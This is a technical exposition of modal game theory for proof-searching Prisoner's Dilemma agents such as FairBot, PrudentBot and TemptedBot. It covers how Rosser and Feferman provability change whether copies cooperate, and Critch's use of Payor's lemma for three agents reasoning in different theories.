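The usual argument for PA, which Duclaux and colleagues use, is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and so its theorems are too. This gives soundness, which is all the protection FairBot needs. The argument will not persuade someone who doubts PA's principle of induction, because it uses induction to get from the axioms to all the theorems. But anyone who already reasons with PA's axioms and believes them has good reason to accept that PA is sound.

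Gerhard Gentzen gave a different argument in 1936, proving PA consistent in a system that has much weaker induction over ordinary numbers but adds induction along a longer ordering, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. This system and PA each prove things that the other does not, so neither is stronger. Gentzen thought that his system avoided the more questionable kinds of reasoning in PA. PA's consistency alone protects the FairBot over PA from exploitation by any opponent that halts.

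The case for ZFC has to be less direct because, by Gödel's second theorem, no part of ZFC can prove that ZFC is consistent unless ZFC is inconsistent. The remaining grounds for trusting it are that its axioms seem true of sets and that mathematicians have long used it without finding a contradiction. ZFC interprets PA, so if ZFC is consistent, PA is too. Trusting ZFC therefore requires at least as much confidence as trusting PA.

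Using a theory for a long time without finding a contradiction is evidence that it is consistent, but much weaker evidence that it is sound. If PA is consistent, mathematicians could work in S forever without deriving a contradiction, and they could not refute its extra axiom by testing numbers, since larger numbers would always remain untested. A long record of use is therefore evidence that a FairBot is safe against programs that halt. To rely on the FairBot against a program like X, a programmer needs some reason to believe that the theory's axioms are true.

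A programmer who wants to assume as little as possible can choose PA instead of ZFC. The FairBot over PA still cooperates with FairBots over ZFC. However, WaitFairBot₀ cooperates with the FairBot over ZFC but not with the FairBot over PA.

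## A program that also tests how its opponent treats a defector

A FairBot over a sound theory never cooperates with a defector, but it does cooperate with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway. FairBot gets 2 in that match, while DefectBot would get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and correct it with a second program, *PrudentBot*. The correction makes cooperation depend more on the programs' axioms. Two FairBots need only a common base theory to cooperate, but PrudentBot cooperates with a FairBot only if it can also prove that the FairBot's theory is consistent.

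### Whether cooperating with CooperateBot is a fault

Barasz and colleagues warn that it is too easy to picture these programs as people, and so to see FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as decency towards a trusting partner. They give a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and you would "cooperate" by going out and infecting your friends. Few people would feel they owed the virus this. Almost anything that shows signs of goal-directed behavior is a CooperateBot in some game of this kind, and FairBot would cooperate with all of them.

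They allow for two exceptions. If a virus could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly, it would no longer be a CooperateBot, and negotiating with it might make sense. And if you cared about viruses roughly as much as you care about your friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

FairBots' cooperation with CooperateBots could also help DefectBots. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 2 from every match, just as a FairBot does, so the payoffs don't stop CooperateBots from becoming common. A DefectBot that arrives later gets 3 from each of them. PrudentBots defect against CooperateBots, so a CooperateBot in a population of PrudentBots gets 0.

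### PrudentBot's two checks

PrudentBot, or PB, cooperates with an opponent X if and only if X passes both of these checks:

- *The cooperation check*: PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- *The DefectBot check*: PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

A proof of φ in PA+1 amounts to a proof of Con(PA) → φ in PA, which lets us write the definition with PA's box alone:

PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(Con(PA) → [X(DB) = D]).

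CooperateBot passes the cooperation check but fails the DefectBot check. It cooperates with DefectBot, and since PA+1 is sound, PA+1 can't prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable, because if PA is sound, no program that defects against it passes the cooperation check.

To achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, a modal agent needs a formula that refers to how its opponent treats some other program, such as DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent of rank 0, whose formula refers only to how the opponent treats that agent, achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Let φ be the agent's formula. FairBot cooperates with the agent only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also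 proves that FairBot cooperates, since FairBot's cooperation just means that such a proof exists. So against both FairBot and CooperateBot, the agent applies φ to a sentence that PA proves, and φ must give the same answer.

Testing how an opponent treats DefectBot is not the best policy in every environment. FairBot gets 2 against a program that treats each opponent the way that opponent treats CooperateBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1. Barasz and colleagues also describe *TrollBot*, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. They state that if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, then a third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other, so no modal agent can do best against all the rest. They don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, and think PrudentBot is "good enough" for the modal agents one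 is likely to meet.

### Why the DefectBot check uses PA+1

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent, and PA can prove this:

PA ⊢ [FB(DB) = D] ↔ Con(PA).

So PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not.

The same equivalence holds with PrudentBot in place of FairBot. DefectBot passes PrudentBot's check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, because DefectBot defects against everyone, including itself. So PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if DefectBot also passes the cooperation check, which again requires PA to be inconsistent. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and even against exact copies of itself.

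With PA+1, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. Let p be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and f be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.
2. The existence of this proof is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it.
3. PA therefore proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot check, and the definition of PrudentBot reduces to PA ⊢ p ↔ □f.
4. FairBot's definition gives PA ⊢ f ↔ □p.
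5. These are the equivalences for two FairBots, so the five-line argument from Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ p ∧ f.

Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason whether or not their code is identical. PA+1 proves that each defects against DefectBot, and PA proves that these proofs exist, so only the two cooperation checks remain.

WaitFairBot₀ also adds a condition to FairBot's, but it fails to cooperate with FairBot over PA because it requires Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. In a match with FairBot, PrudentBot requires only that PA+1 *proves* Con(PA), and PA can prove this by exhibiting the proof. PA can likewise prove any true condition that asserts only that some proof exists, so adding such a condition doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

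### FairBots over other theories

The same equivalence holds for a FairBot over any theory T that PA can prove includes PA. Such a FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if T is inconsistent. It therefore passes PrudentBot's DefectBot check exactly when

PA+1 ⊢ Con(T).

For T = PA+1, this would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do, so PrudentBot defects. PA+1 is sound, so it does not prove the false statement that PrudentBot cooperates, and the FairBot defects too. Each gets 1, although both programs are unexploitable and their theories differ by a single true axiom.

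*Is there only one FairBot?* lists the FairBot over PA+1 as another rank-0 program that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself but is not equivalent to FairBot over PA. PrudentBot defects against both this program and the earlier example, the □□Q program, because each cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is inconsistent.

PrudentBot and the FairBot over ZFC also defect against each other, and here replacing PA+1 with PA+2 or PA+1000 would not help. ZFC proves every theorem of PA+n, for every n, so if some PA+n proved Con(ZFC), ZFC would prove it too and, by Gödel's second theorem, would be inconsistent.

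By contrast, the FairBot over the unsound theory S, which is PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA), passes the check. PA proves that S is consistent if PA is, so PA+1 proves Con(S). The DefectBot check is again satisfied, so PrudentBot behaves like a FairBot over PA in this match. PA is the common base, and both programs cooperate.

So PrudentBot cooperates with a FairBot whose theory contains a falsehood and defects against FairBots over PA+1 and ZFC. The DefectBot check tests for only one mistake, cooperating with DefectBot, and a FairBot with a consistent theory doesn't make it. Whether a FairBot passes therefore depends on how hard it is to prove its theory consistent.

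The table gives PrudentBot's move first and assumes that PA and ZFC are sound.

| FairBot over | Does PA+1 prove this theory consistent? | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | C, C |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | yes | C, C |
| PA+1 | no | D, D |
| ZFC | no | D, D |
| PA+1 with the axiom ¬Con(PA+1) | no | D, C |
| PA with the axiom 0 = 1 | no | D, C |

In the last two rows PrudentBot exploits the FairBot. The final theory is inconsistent, so its FairBot cooperates with everyone. The theory above it is consistent, but it proves that PA+1 is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including whatever the DefectBot check requires. The theory also proves that PA proves its own inconsistency, and from this that PA proves that the FairBot cooperates. The FairBot concludes that it passes both checks, so it cooperates, but PrudentBot defects.

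### No FairBot cooperates with both PrudentBot and WaitFairBot₀

Strengthening FairBot's theory from PA to PA+1 loses it cooperation with PrudentBot but gains it cooperation with WaitFairBot₀. Let w be "WaitFairBot₀ cooperates with this FairBot" and g be "this FairBot cooperates with WaitFairBot₀". The proof for the FairBot over ZFC also works for PA+1, because the only thing it uses from ZFC beyond PA is Con(PA), which is an axiom of PA+1. If PA proves g, then PA+1 proves w, and g follows. So PA ⊢ □g → g, and by Löb's theorem PA proves g and both programs cooperate. The argument fails for a FairBot over PA, because from a proof of g PA can derive only Con(PA) → w, and that FairBot needs a proof of w itself.

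| | PrudentBot | WaitFairBot₀ |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot over PA** | C, C | D, D |
| **FairBot over PA+1** | D, D | C, C |

No other theory T gives a FairBot that cooperates with both WaitFairBot₀ and PrudentBot, provided PA can prove that T includes PA. A FairBot over T cooperates with WaitFairBot₀ only if T proves w, and w implies Con(PA), so T must prove everything that PA+1 proves. The FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other only if PA+1 proves Con(T). But then PA+1 would also prove Con(PA+1), which is impossible.

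The pattern continues for the rest of the WaitFairBot family. By definition, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates, where PA+0 is PA. A FairBot over PA+m cooperates with WaitFairBot_K exactly when m is greater than K.

PrudentBot itself fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot₀ because PA cannot prove that WaitFairBot₀ cooperates with any opponent, so WaitFairBot₀ fails the cooperation check. It passes the DefectBot check, since it would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA were both consistent and inconsistent, and so even PA proves that it defects.

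### A stronger theory for the DefectBot check

PrudentBot's DefectBot check need not use PA+1. Barasz and colleagues point out that using a much higher PA+n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. If the check uses PA+n, PrudentBot cooperates with the FairBot over PA+m for every m less than n. With PA+2, it already cooperates with the FairBot over PA+1 and with the □□Q program. A FairBot over PA+1 can then cooperate with both this PrudentBot and WaitFairBot₀.

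Raising n is safe because the cooperation check alone protects PrudentBot from exploitation, and that check still uses PA. If the programmer mistakenly chooses an inconsistent theory for the DefectBot check, every opponent passes that check and PrudentBot acts exactly like FairBot over PA, which is still unexploitable. The programmer loses only the extra unit that PrudentBot gets from CooperateBot.

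A higher n doesn't make it harder for a FairBot to cooperate with PrudentBot, either. The FairBot has to verify only that some proof in PA+n exists, and PA can verify this however large n is. But a third program would need stronger axioms to prove how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot. PA+2 proves that the original version defects against CooperateBot. For the version with PA+n, the proof needs PA+(n+1), because that version would cooperate with CooperateBot if PA+n were inconsistent.

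A programmer could also use ZFC for the DefectBot check. ZFC proves the consistency of every PA+n, so this PrudentBot cooperates with the FairBots over all of them. For it to cooperate with the FairBot over ZFC as well, the programmer could add an axiom that an inaccessible cardinal, a certain very large set, exists, since the enlarged theory proves Con(ZFC). These programs are not modal agents as defined earlier, because the box in a modal agent's formula stands for provability in PA.

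No choice of theory for the DefectBot check lets PrudentBot cooperate with every sound FairBot. If the check uses a consistent theory U that contains PA, then U does not prove Con(U), so PrudentBot defects against the FairBot over U. This limit does not apply between two FairBots, because neither has to prove that the other's theory is consistent.

### Two PrudentBots with different theories

Suppose now that both players submit PrudentBots, but with different theories. The first uses T₁ for the cooperation check and U₁ for the DefectBot check, and the second uses T₂ and U₂. The following rule is worked out from the definitions. Assume that all four theories are sound and include PA, and that PA can prove this inclusion, so that PA is a common base. Then the two programs cooperate exactly when

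U₁ ⊢ Con(T₂) and U₂ ⊢ Con(T₁).

DefectBot passes the second program's DefectBot check, and it passes that program's cooperation check only if T₂ is inconsistent. So the statement that the second program defects against DefectBot is provably equivalent to Con(T₂). The first program's DefectBot check therefore tests whether U₁ proves Con(T₂), and by the same argument, the second program's tests whether U₂ proves Con(T₁).

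If both proofs exist, PA proves that they exist. Both DefectBot checks drop out, leaving a FairBot over T₁ against a FairBot over T₂, and the derivation from a common base shows that they cooperate. If U₁ does not prove Con(T₂), the first program defects. T₂ is sound and so does not prove that the first program cooperates, and the second program defects as well. The other case is the same with the programs exchanged. (PA could give way to a weaker base, as it can for FairBots, if the base proves true Σ1 sentences and can follow these steps.)

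| First PrudentBot (T₁, U₁) | Second PrudentBot (T₂, U₂) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PA, PA+1 | PA, PA+100 | C, C |
| PA, PA+1 | PA+1, PA+2 | D, D |
| PA, PA+100 | PA+99, PA+1000 | C, C |
| PA, PA+1 | ZFC, ZFC + Con(ZFC) | D, D |
| PA, ZFC + Con(ZFC) | ZFC, ZFC + Con(ZFC) | C, C |

In the second row, PA+2 proves Con(PA), so the second program's DefectBot check succeeds. But PA+1 does not prove Con(PA+1), so the first program's check fails, and one failed check is enough to make both programs defect. Each of these PrudentBots would cooperate with a copy of itself.

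The rule has no condition on the consistency of U₁ or U₂, so a programmer can strengthen the theory for the DefectBot check without losing any partner. Strengthening the theory for the cooperation check lets the program recognise cooperation by opponents such as WaitFairBot₀, but an opposing PrudentBot then needs a stronger theory to prove the cooperation-check theory consistent. This supports Barasz and colleagues' recommendation to use PA for the cooperation check and a much stronger theory for the DefectBot check.

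### A design that does not mention DefectBot

*Yet More Modal Combat*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a program that also defects against CooperateBot but considers only the match it is playing. The post objects that PrudentBot has to imagine a world in which someone has replaced its code with DefectBot's, and that a real opponent might notice the anomaly and decide that investigating it mattered more than the game. A commenter replied that nothing like this happens in the formal model, where the opponent's move against DefectBot is just the result of giving the opponent's formula a different input.

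The program uses a weak theory V and a strong theory U, for example PA and PA+1. It follows these rules, and one commenter suggested calling it *TemptedBot*:

- If V proves that the opponent cooperates, defect.
- Otherwise, if U proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

Some of the properties the post claims for TemptedBot are easy to confirm. V proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so TemptedBot defects against it. If U is sound, TemptedBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so it cannot be exploited. Its rules refer only to how the opponent treats TemptedBot.

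It also cooperates with itself. Take V to be PA and U to be PA+1, and let e be "TemptedBot cooperates with its copy". Then

e ↔ (¬□e ∧ □_PA+1 e).

If PA proved e, it would prove ¬□e, which implies that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. So PA would prove Con(PA) and would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA+1, which has Con(PA) as an axiom, so PA+1 proves ¬□e. Within PA+1, e is then equivalent to □_PA+1 e, and Löb's theorem for PA+1 gives e. Cooperation is therefore provable in PA+1 but not in PA, so both copies cooperate.

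The post also claims that TemptedBot cooperates with some FairBots, but commenters found limits to this. If V is PA, TemptedBot and the FairBot over PA defect against each other, which follows from the theorem about rank-0 agents. More generally, one commenter noted that TemptedBot can cooperate with a FairBot over T only if T proves that V is consistent.

If the searches have no length limit, TemptedBot and a FairBot can never both cooperate, whatever theory the FairBot uses. "The FairBot cooperates" means that a certain proof exists, so it is a Σ1 sentence. If it is true, V proves it, since even Robinson arithmetic proves every true Σ1 sentence, and TemptedBot then defects. TemptedBot also defects against any ordinary program that halts and returns C, because V can reproduce its run. TemptedBot therefore cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation no finite calculation can confirm.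 Its own copies are such opponents, because each cooperates only if V has no proof of a certain statement. The post mentions a version in which both searches use PA but the weak one stops at much shorter proofs. This argument does not cover that version, because its weak search could miss the proof that a FairBot cooperates.

Finally, the post claims that TemptedBot cooperates with similar designs, even if their theories differ. It argues that neither weak theory can prove that the other program cooperates. If the strong theories can prove this too, the match reduces to one between FairBots. The post says they should be able to for most sensible choices of theories, but they can't if one weak theory is PA and the other is PA+1.

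Let a be "the TemptedBot with PA as its weak theory cooperates" and b be "the TemptedBot with PA+1 as its weak theory cooperates". Suppose both use the same sound theory U, such as ZFC, as their strong theory. Since b implies that PA+1 is consistent, and therefore that PA is, a proof of b in PA would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 proves that no such proof exists, so it also proves that a is equivalent to □_U b, a Σ1 sentence. If a were true, U would prove b, and b would be true because U is sound. But PA+1 would also prove □_U b and hence a, so the second TemptedBot would defect, making b false. This is a contradiction, so a is false. Since U is sound, it does not prove a, so b is false as well and both programs defect.

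The result is the same when a TemptedBot that uses Robinson arithmetic, which the post suggests as a weak theory, plays one that uses PA. For any given sentence, PA proves that if Robinson arithmetic proves the sentence, the sentence is true. PA can use this to show that Robinson arithmetic does not prove that the other TemptedBot cooperates, and the rest of the argument follows.

Two TemptedBots with PA as their weak theory cooperate if one has PA+1 as its strong theory and the other has PA+2. Two PrudentBots can cooperate even if their weak theories differ in a similar way, as long as their strong theories are high enough. For example, a PrudentBot with PA and PA+100 cooperates with a PrudentBot with PA+1 and PA+100, because PA+100 proves that both PA and PA+1 are consistent.

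## The same theorems under a different definition of proof

PrudentBot needs PA+1 for its DefectBot check because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. We can remove this obstacle by changing FairBot's definition of a proof while keeping the same theorems. However, the changed FairBot may no longer cooperate with copies of itself. That cooperation relies on Löb's theorem, which depends on how a program defines "provable" as well as on which sentences are provable.

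### Henkin's question

Let a be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". By FairBot's definition, PA ⊢ a ↔ □a, so a is equivalent to the statement that PA proves a. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used for "provable", as Halbach and Visser recount in *The Henkin Sentence*. He allowed any formula P such that the theory proves P(⌜φ⌝) exactly when it proves φ. He constructed one such formula with a provable Henkin sentence and another with a refutable one.

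Henkin suggested simpler examples, and his refutable one translates easily into a program. Let K be a FairBot that ignores proofs of one sentence, "K cooperates with K". K defects against an exact copy of itself, and PA can prove this from the code. If PA is consistent, it therefore has no proof of the ignored sentence, so K accepts exactly the theorems of PA, as FairBot does. Yet FairBot cooperates with its exact copies and K does not. Unlike CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies, K does cooperate with a version of itself that has an added comment, because K doesn't ignore proofs about that match and the usual argument from Löb's theorem applies.

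In a 1954 review, Henkin objected to Kreisel's answer on the grounds that "φ is provable or φ is the sentence q" is a different proposition from "φ is provable", even if both are true of the same sentences. Löb answered the question for the standard formula in 1955 by proving that all its Henkin sentences are provable. Halbach and Visser point out that the formula behind K violates the second derivability condition, the one for modus ponens.

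With ordinary provability, "both cooperate" is the only solution of FairBot's equation, s ↔ □s. PA proves ⊤ ↔ □⊤, where ⊤ is a fixed theorem such as 0 = 0, but it cannot prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥, because that would prove its own consistency.

The forum post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes mutual defection as a "circle of suspicion", in which each player defects because the other might. Under J. Barkley Rosser's and Solomon Feferman's definitions of proof, mutual defection really is a second solution.

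### Acting on whichever proof comes first

Suppose that a FairBot goes through all texts in a fixed order and acts on the first proof that settles its opponent's move.

```
def RosserFairBot(opponent):
    for text in all_texts():
        if is_PA_proof(text, "opponent cooperates with me"):
            return C
        if is_PA_proof(text, "opponent defects against me"):
            return D
```

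If the search never ends, the program counts as defecting. The formula □_Ros φ means that some PA-proof of φ comes before every PA-proof of ¬φ. Rosser devised this notion, called *Rosser provability*, to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If PA is consistent, it never proves both φ and ¬φ, so □_Ros φ is true exactly when □φ is.

But PA can prove more about □_Ros than about □. If PA refutes φ, it also proves ¬□_Ros φ (Kurahashi 2019, *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*), because the refutation has a definite place in the order and PA can check that none of the finitely many earlier texts proves φ. PA therefore proves that the Rosser FairBot defects against DefectBot, so that program would pass PrudentBot's DefectBot check even if the check used PA instead of PA+1.

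The Rosser FairBot can also prove more about its own safety. Let q be "the opponent cooperates". Its safety claim is □_Ros q → q, which PA proves whenever it proves or refutes q. An ordinary FairBot can prove its safety only against opponents with which it cooperates. The Rosser FairBot can also prove its safety against every program that halts and defects. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable if PA is sound.

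Under Rosser provability, cooperation is no longer guaranteed. When the Rosser FairBot plays its copy, the equation is s ↔ □_Ros s. PA proves both ⊤ ↔ □_Ros ⊤ and ⊥ ↔ □_Ros ⊥, the second because it refutes ⊥. "Both cooperate" and "both defect" are therefore both solutions, and the same holds for two Rosser FairBots with different code.

More generally, Kurahashi (2014) notes in *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles* that every sentence that PA proves or refutes solves the equation. Some proof orders also have solutions that PA can neither prove nor refute, while others have no such solutions. If the sentence about the two programs is one of these undecided solutions, neither search finds a proof, and both programs defect.

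The ordinary argument for cooperation fails because Löb's theorem does not hold for □_Ros. PA proves □_Ros ⊥ → ⊥, but it does not prove ⊥. The first derivability condition still holds, so the other two, the condition for modus ponens and □φ → □□φ, cannot both hold for any order of proofs. Kurahashi reports that David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found orders for which both fail, and that later authors found orders that satisfy the condition for modus ponens and others that satisfy □φ → □□φ.

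Löb's theorem still holds for the ordinary □, but applying it would require PA to prove that the Rosser FairBot cooperates if a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. PA would have to rule out an earlier proof that the opponent defects, which in general requires assuming that PA is consistent. The Rosser FairBot accepts every theorem of PA, but PA cannot prove this, so provable inclusion fails in the sense used for PA and ZFC.

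Guaspari and Solovay mainly studied the opposite equation, s ↔ ¬□_Ros s, whose solutions are called *Rosser sentences*. PA can neither prove nor refute any of them. Kurahashi and Visser (2025) report in *Extensional Independence* that whether all the solutions are equivalent again depends on how one constructs the predicate. Halbach and Visser write that Kreisel never found this work convincing and hoped that some natural condition was missing.

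### How the order of proofs can decide the match

These results concern solutions of an equation, but two actual programs make definite moves. A proposal from informal online discussions of FairBot would steer the Rosser version towards cooperation by having it first search all proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that the opponent cooperates. Only then would it start looking for both kinds of proof.

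Let a be "this program cooperates with its copy", and let □_k φ mean that PA has a proof of φ with at most k symbols. No proof of defection can interrupt the head start, so PA proves

□_k a → a.

Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. If *k* is large enough, it yields a proof of *a* with at most *k* symbols. The program finds this proof during its head start and cooperates.

The same argument works in reverse if proofs of *defection* get the head start. PA then proves □_k ¬a → ¬a, where a is now about the new program. For large enough k, PA has a proof of ¬a with at most k symbols, so the program finds a proof that its copy defects, and it defects too. Both programs accept exactly the theorems of PA and differ only in the order in which they check proofs. Two ordinary FairBots with these orders would cooperate.

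PA does not contradict itself if it proves that one program cooperates with its copy and that the other defects. The order is part of each program's code, so the two theorems are about different programs.

### Accepting only axioms that are consistent together

Under Feferman's definition, published in 1960, a proof may use an axiom of PA only if that axiom and all those with smaller code numbers are consistent together. □_Fef φ means that φ has a proof of this kind. If PA is consistent, every axiom is allowed, so □_Fef φ is true exactly when □φ is.

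PA also proves □_Fef φ for each of its theorems φ. Kurahashi and Visser attribute this to PA's *essential reflexivity*. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. PA proves each of these consistency statements separately, but it doesn't prove that they all hold, which would give a proof of Con(PA) and contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

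A FairBot that uses □_Fef is an arithmetical formula, so it counts as a player in Barasz and colleagues' sense. It is not an ordinary program, because it must confirm that a set of axioms is consistent, that is, that an endless search for a contradiction would never succeed. A programmer could let it accept a PA-proof of consistency instead. But PA proves that every finite set of its axioms has a PA-proof of consistency, so the new test is provably equivalent to FairBot's, and the program cooperates with its copies as FairBot does.

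The Feferman FairBot is as safe as FairBot, since □_Fef φ is true only if PA proves φ. PA also proves that the Feferman FairBot defects against DefectBot. But the equation for a match between copies, s ↔ □_Fef s, again has "both defect" as a solution. PA proves ¬□_Fef ⊥ directly from the definition, because a consistent set of axioms cannot prove a contradiction, and ⊥ ↔ □_Fef ⊥ follows. "Both cooperate" is also a solution, because PA proves □_Fef ⊤.

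The third condition, □φ → □□φ, fails here. Kurahashi notes that □_Fef is not Σ1, since it includes the claim that a search for a contradiction fails. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, but it need not prove more complicated true sentences like these. The modus ponens condition holds, because if one initial part of the list proves φ and another proves φ → ψ, the longer part contains the shorter and so proves ψ. Provable inclusion holds in only one direction. PA proves □_Fef φ → □φ for every φ, but if it also proved □⊥ → □_Fef ⊥, it would prove its own consistency.

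Halbach and Visser report Visser's result that s ↔ □_Fef s has infinitely many solutions, no two of them provably equivalent. If PA is sound, any solution s that PA does not prove is false, because □_Fef s is false for that s. Every solution except the provable one therefore describes mutual defection. By contrast, the equation s ↔ ¬□_Fef s has only one solution under fairly natural assumptions.

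Matches between such players are also harder to work out in general. Using GL, the laws of ordinary provability, a computer can find the moves of any two modal agents. *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018) reports that logicians had not yet found the exact laws for Feferman's predicate, although Volodya Shavrukov had found them for one predicate like it.

### Two tests that provably agree

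Two variants of the Feferman FairBot make opposite moves against their own copies. The example follows from the definitions and needs no theorem about limited proof length. Let B be the theory whose axioms are the first N axioms of PA, with N large enough for B to include IΣ₁, so that Löb's theorem holds for B. The two players test the sentence φ, "the opponent cooperates with me", as follows:

- *EagerBot* cooperates if B proves φ or □_Fef φ is true.
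- *WaryBot* cooperates if □_Fef φ is true and B does not prove ¬φ.

PA proves that both tests agree with □_Fef for every sentence φ. PA proves that B is consistent, so whatever B proves is also provable in Feferman's sense. If □_Fef φ is true, B cannot prove ¬φ, because some consistent part of the list would then prove both φ and ¬φ.

Let e be "EagerBot cooperates with its copy". From EagerBot's definition, B proves □_B e → e. By Löb's theorem, B proves e, so the copies cooperate. Let w be "WaryBot cooperates with its copy". From WaryBot's definition, B proves □_B ¬w → ¬w. By Löb's theorem, B proves ¬w, so the copies defect.

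With Feferman's definition, two tests may lead to different moves even if PA proves that they always agree. Ordinary FairBots don't have this problem. If PA proves that a test is equivalent to □, a player that uses it satisfies s ↔ □s when it plays its copy, and cooperation is the only solution.

### A design that still cooperates

Payor's second program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates if the program itself provably cooperates, and it cooperates if it finds one. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains this condition in terms of "betrayal", which means defecting against a player that provably cooperates. The program defects if and only if it cannot rule out that its opponent will betray it.

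With ordinary provability, Payor's design is equivalent to FairBot. With Feferman's definition, the two designs can differ, because the proof that they are equivalent uses Löb's theorem. If two players use the Feferman version of Payor's design with the same list of axioms, then P ↔ □(□P → Q) and Q ↔ □(□Q → P), where P means "the first player cooperates", Q means "the second player cooperates", and □ is □_Fef.

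1. Q implies □P → Q, so the first two derivability conditions give PA ⊢ □Q → □(□P → Q).
2. By the definition of P, this means PA ⊢ □Q → P. In other words, the first player never betrays the second.
3. In the same way, PA ⊢ □P → Q.
4. The first derivability condition gives PA ⊢ □(□P → Q), so PA ⊢ P.
5. Applying the same condition to step 2 gives PA ⊢ □(□Q → P), so PA ⊢ Q.

The post's argument does not need the third derivability condition, as the comments on the post note. Only that condition fails for Feferman's definition of proof, so both players still cooperate under it. The argument also works for Rosser provability if the proofs are ordered so that the modus ponens condition holds.

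## Three agents with three theories

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch uses Payor's lemma to prove that three agents cooperate even though each reasons in a different theory. The proof is short and assumes less about the theories than the derivation for PA and ZFC. However, if the theories differ, a defector can exploit some of these agents, even ones whose theories are sound.

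### The rule that each agent follows

Call the agents A, B and C, and let the same letters stand for the sentences "A cooperates", "B cooperates" and "C cooperates". E is the sentence A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". The agents search for proofs in the theories T_A, T_B and T_C, each of which proves everything that PA proves. Write □_A φ for "T_A proves φ", and similarly for the others. □_E φ means that all three theories prove φ:

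□_E φ = □_A φ ∧ □_B φ ∧ □_C φ.

Critch's theorem assumes that PA can prove the following from the agents' source code:

- □_A(□_E E → E) → A
- □_B(□_E E → E) → B
- □_C(□_E E → E) → C

Each agent cooperates if its own theory proves "if all three theories prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". The conclusion is that PA proves E. Critch states the theorem for three agents as an illustration, but the proof works for any number.

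Unlike FairBots, Critch's agents have to identify each other's theories, because □_E appears in the rule. Each agent's file must therefore contain a proof checker that the others can find.

### Payor's lemma

The theorem depends on the following lemma:

if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Here □ can be any formula for provability that satisfies the first two derivability conditions. Critch proves the lemma in six lines:

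1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), because a true sentence follows from anything.
2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by condition 1.
6. PA ⊢ x, from lines 5 and 3.

Critch first stated the lemma with "if and only if" in the assumption, then noticed that the proof uses only one direction. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, he lets x mean that everyone in a group cooperates and reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy". The lemma then assumes that the group cooperates if it is verifiably trustworthy. Line 4 of the proof shows that the group is trustworthy, line 5 that it is verifiably trustworthy, and line 6 that it cooperates.

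To prove the theorem, combine the three agents' rules into one. If all three theories prove □_E E → E, then A, B and C all cooperate, so

PA ⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E.

This is the lemma's assumption with E for x and □_E for □, so line 4 of the lemma becomes □_E E → E, and PA proves E. All three theories therefore prove E, and each agent finds the proof it is looking for.

The lemma applies because □_E satisfies both conditions. If PA proves φ, then all three theories prove φ, and PA can verify the three proofs. If all three theories prove both φ and φ → ψ, then all three prove ψ. This argument needs the theories to include PA, but PA doesn't have to *prove* that they do. The two-agent derivation from a common base needed that too.

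### How the lemma compares with Löb's theorem

Payor's lemma needs only the first two derivability conditions. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that it therefore holds in every *normal* modal logic, the family of logics that contain those two conditions. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also needs the third condition and the diagonal lemma, although Critch writes that the two results use the same rules, and *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* repeats this.

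Löb's theorem fails for Feferman's definition of proof, because PA proves □_Fef ⊥ → ⊥ but does not prove ⊥. The same example does not break Payor's lemma. To apply the lemma to ⊥, we would need PA to prove □_Fef(□_Fef ⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which it cannot do because □_Fef(□_Fef ⊥ → ⊥) is true and ⊥ is false.

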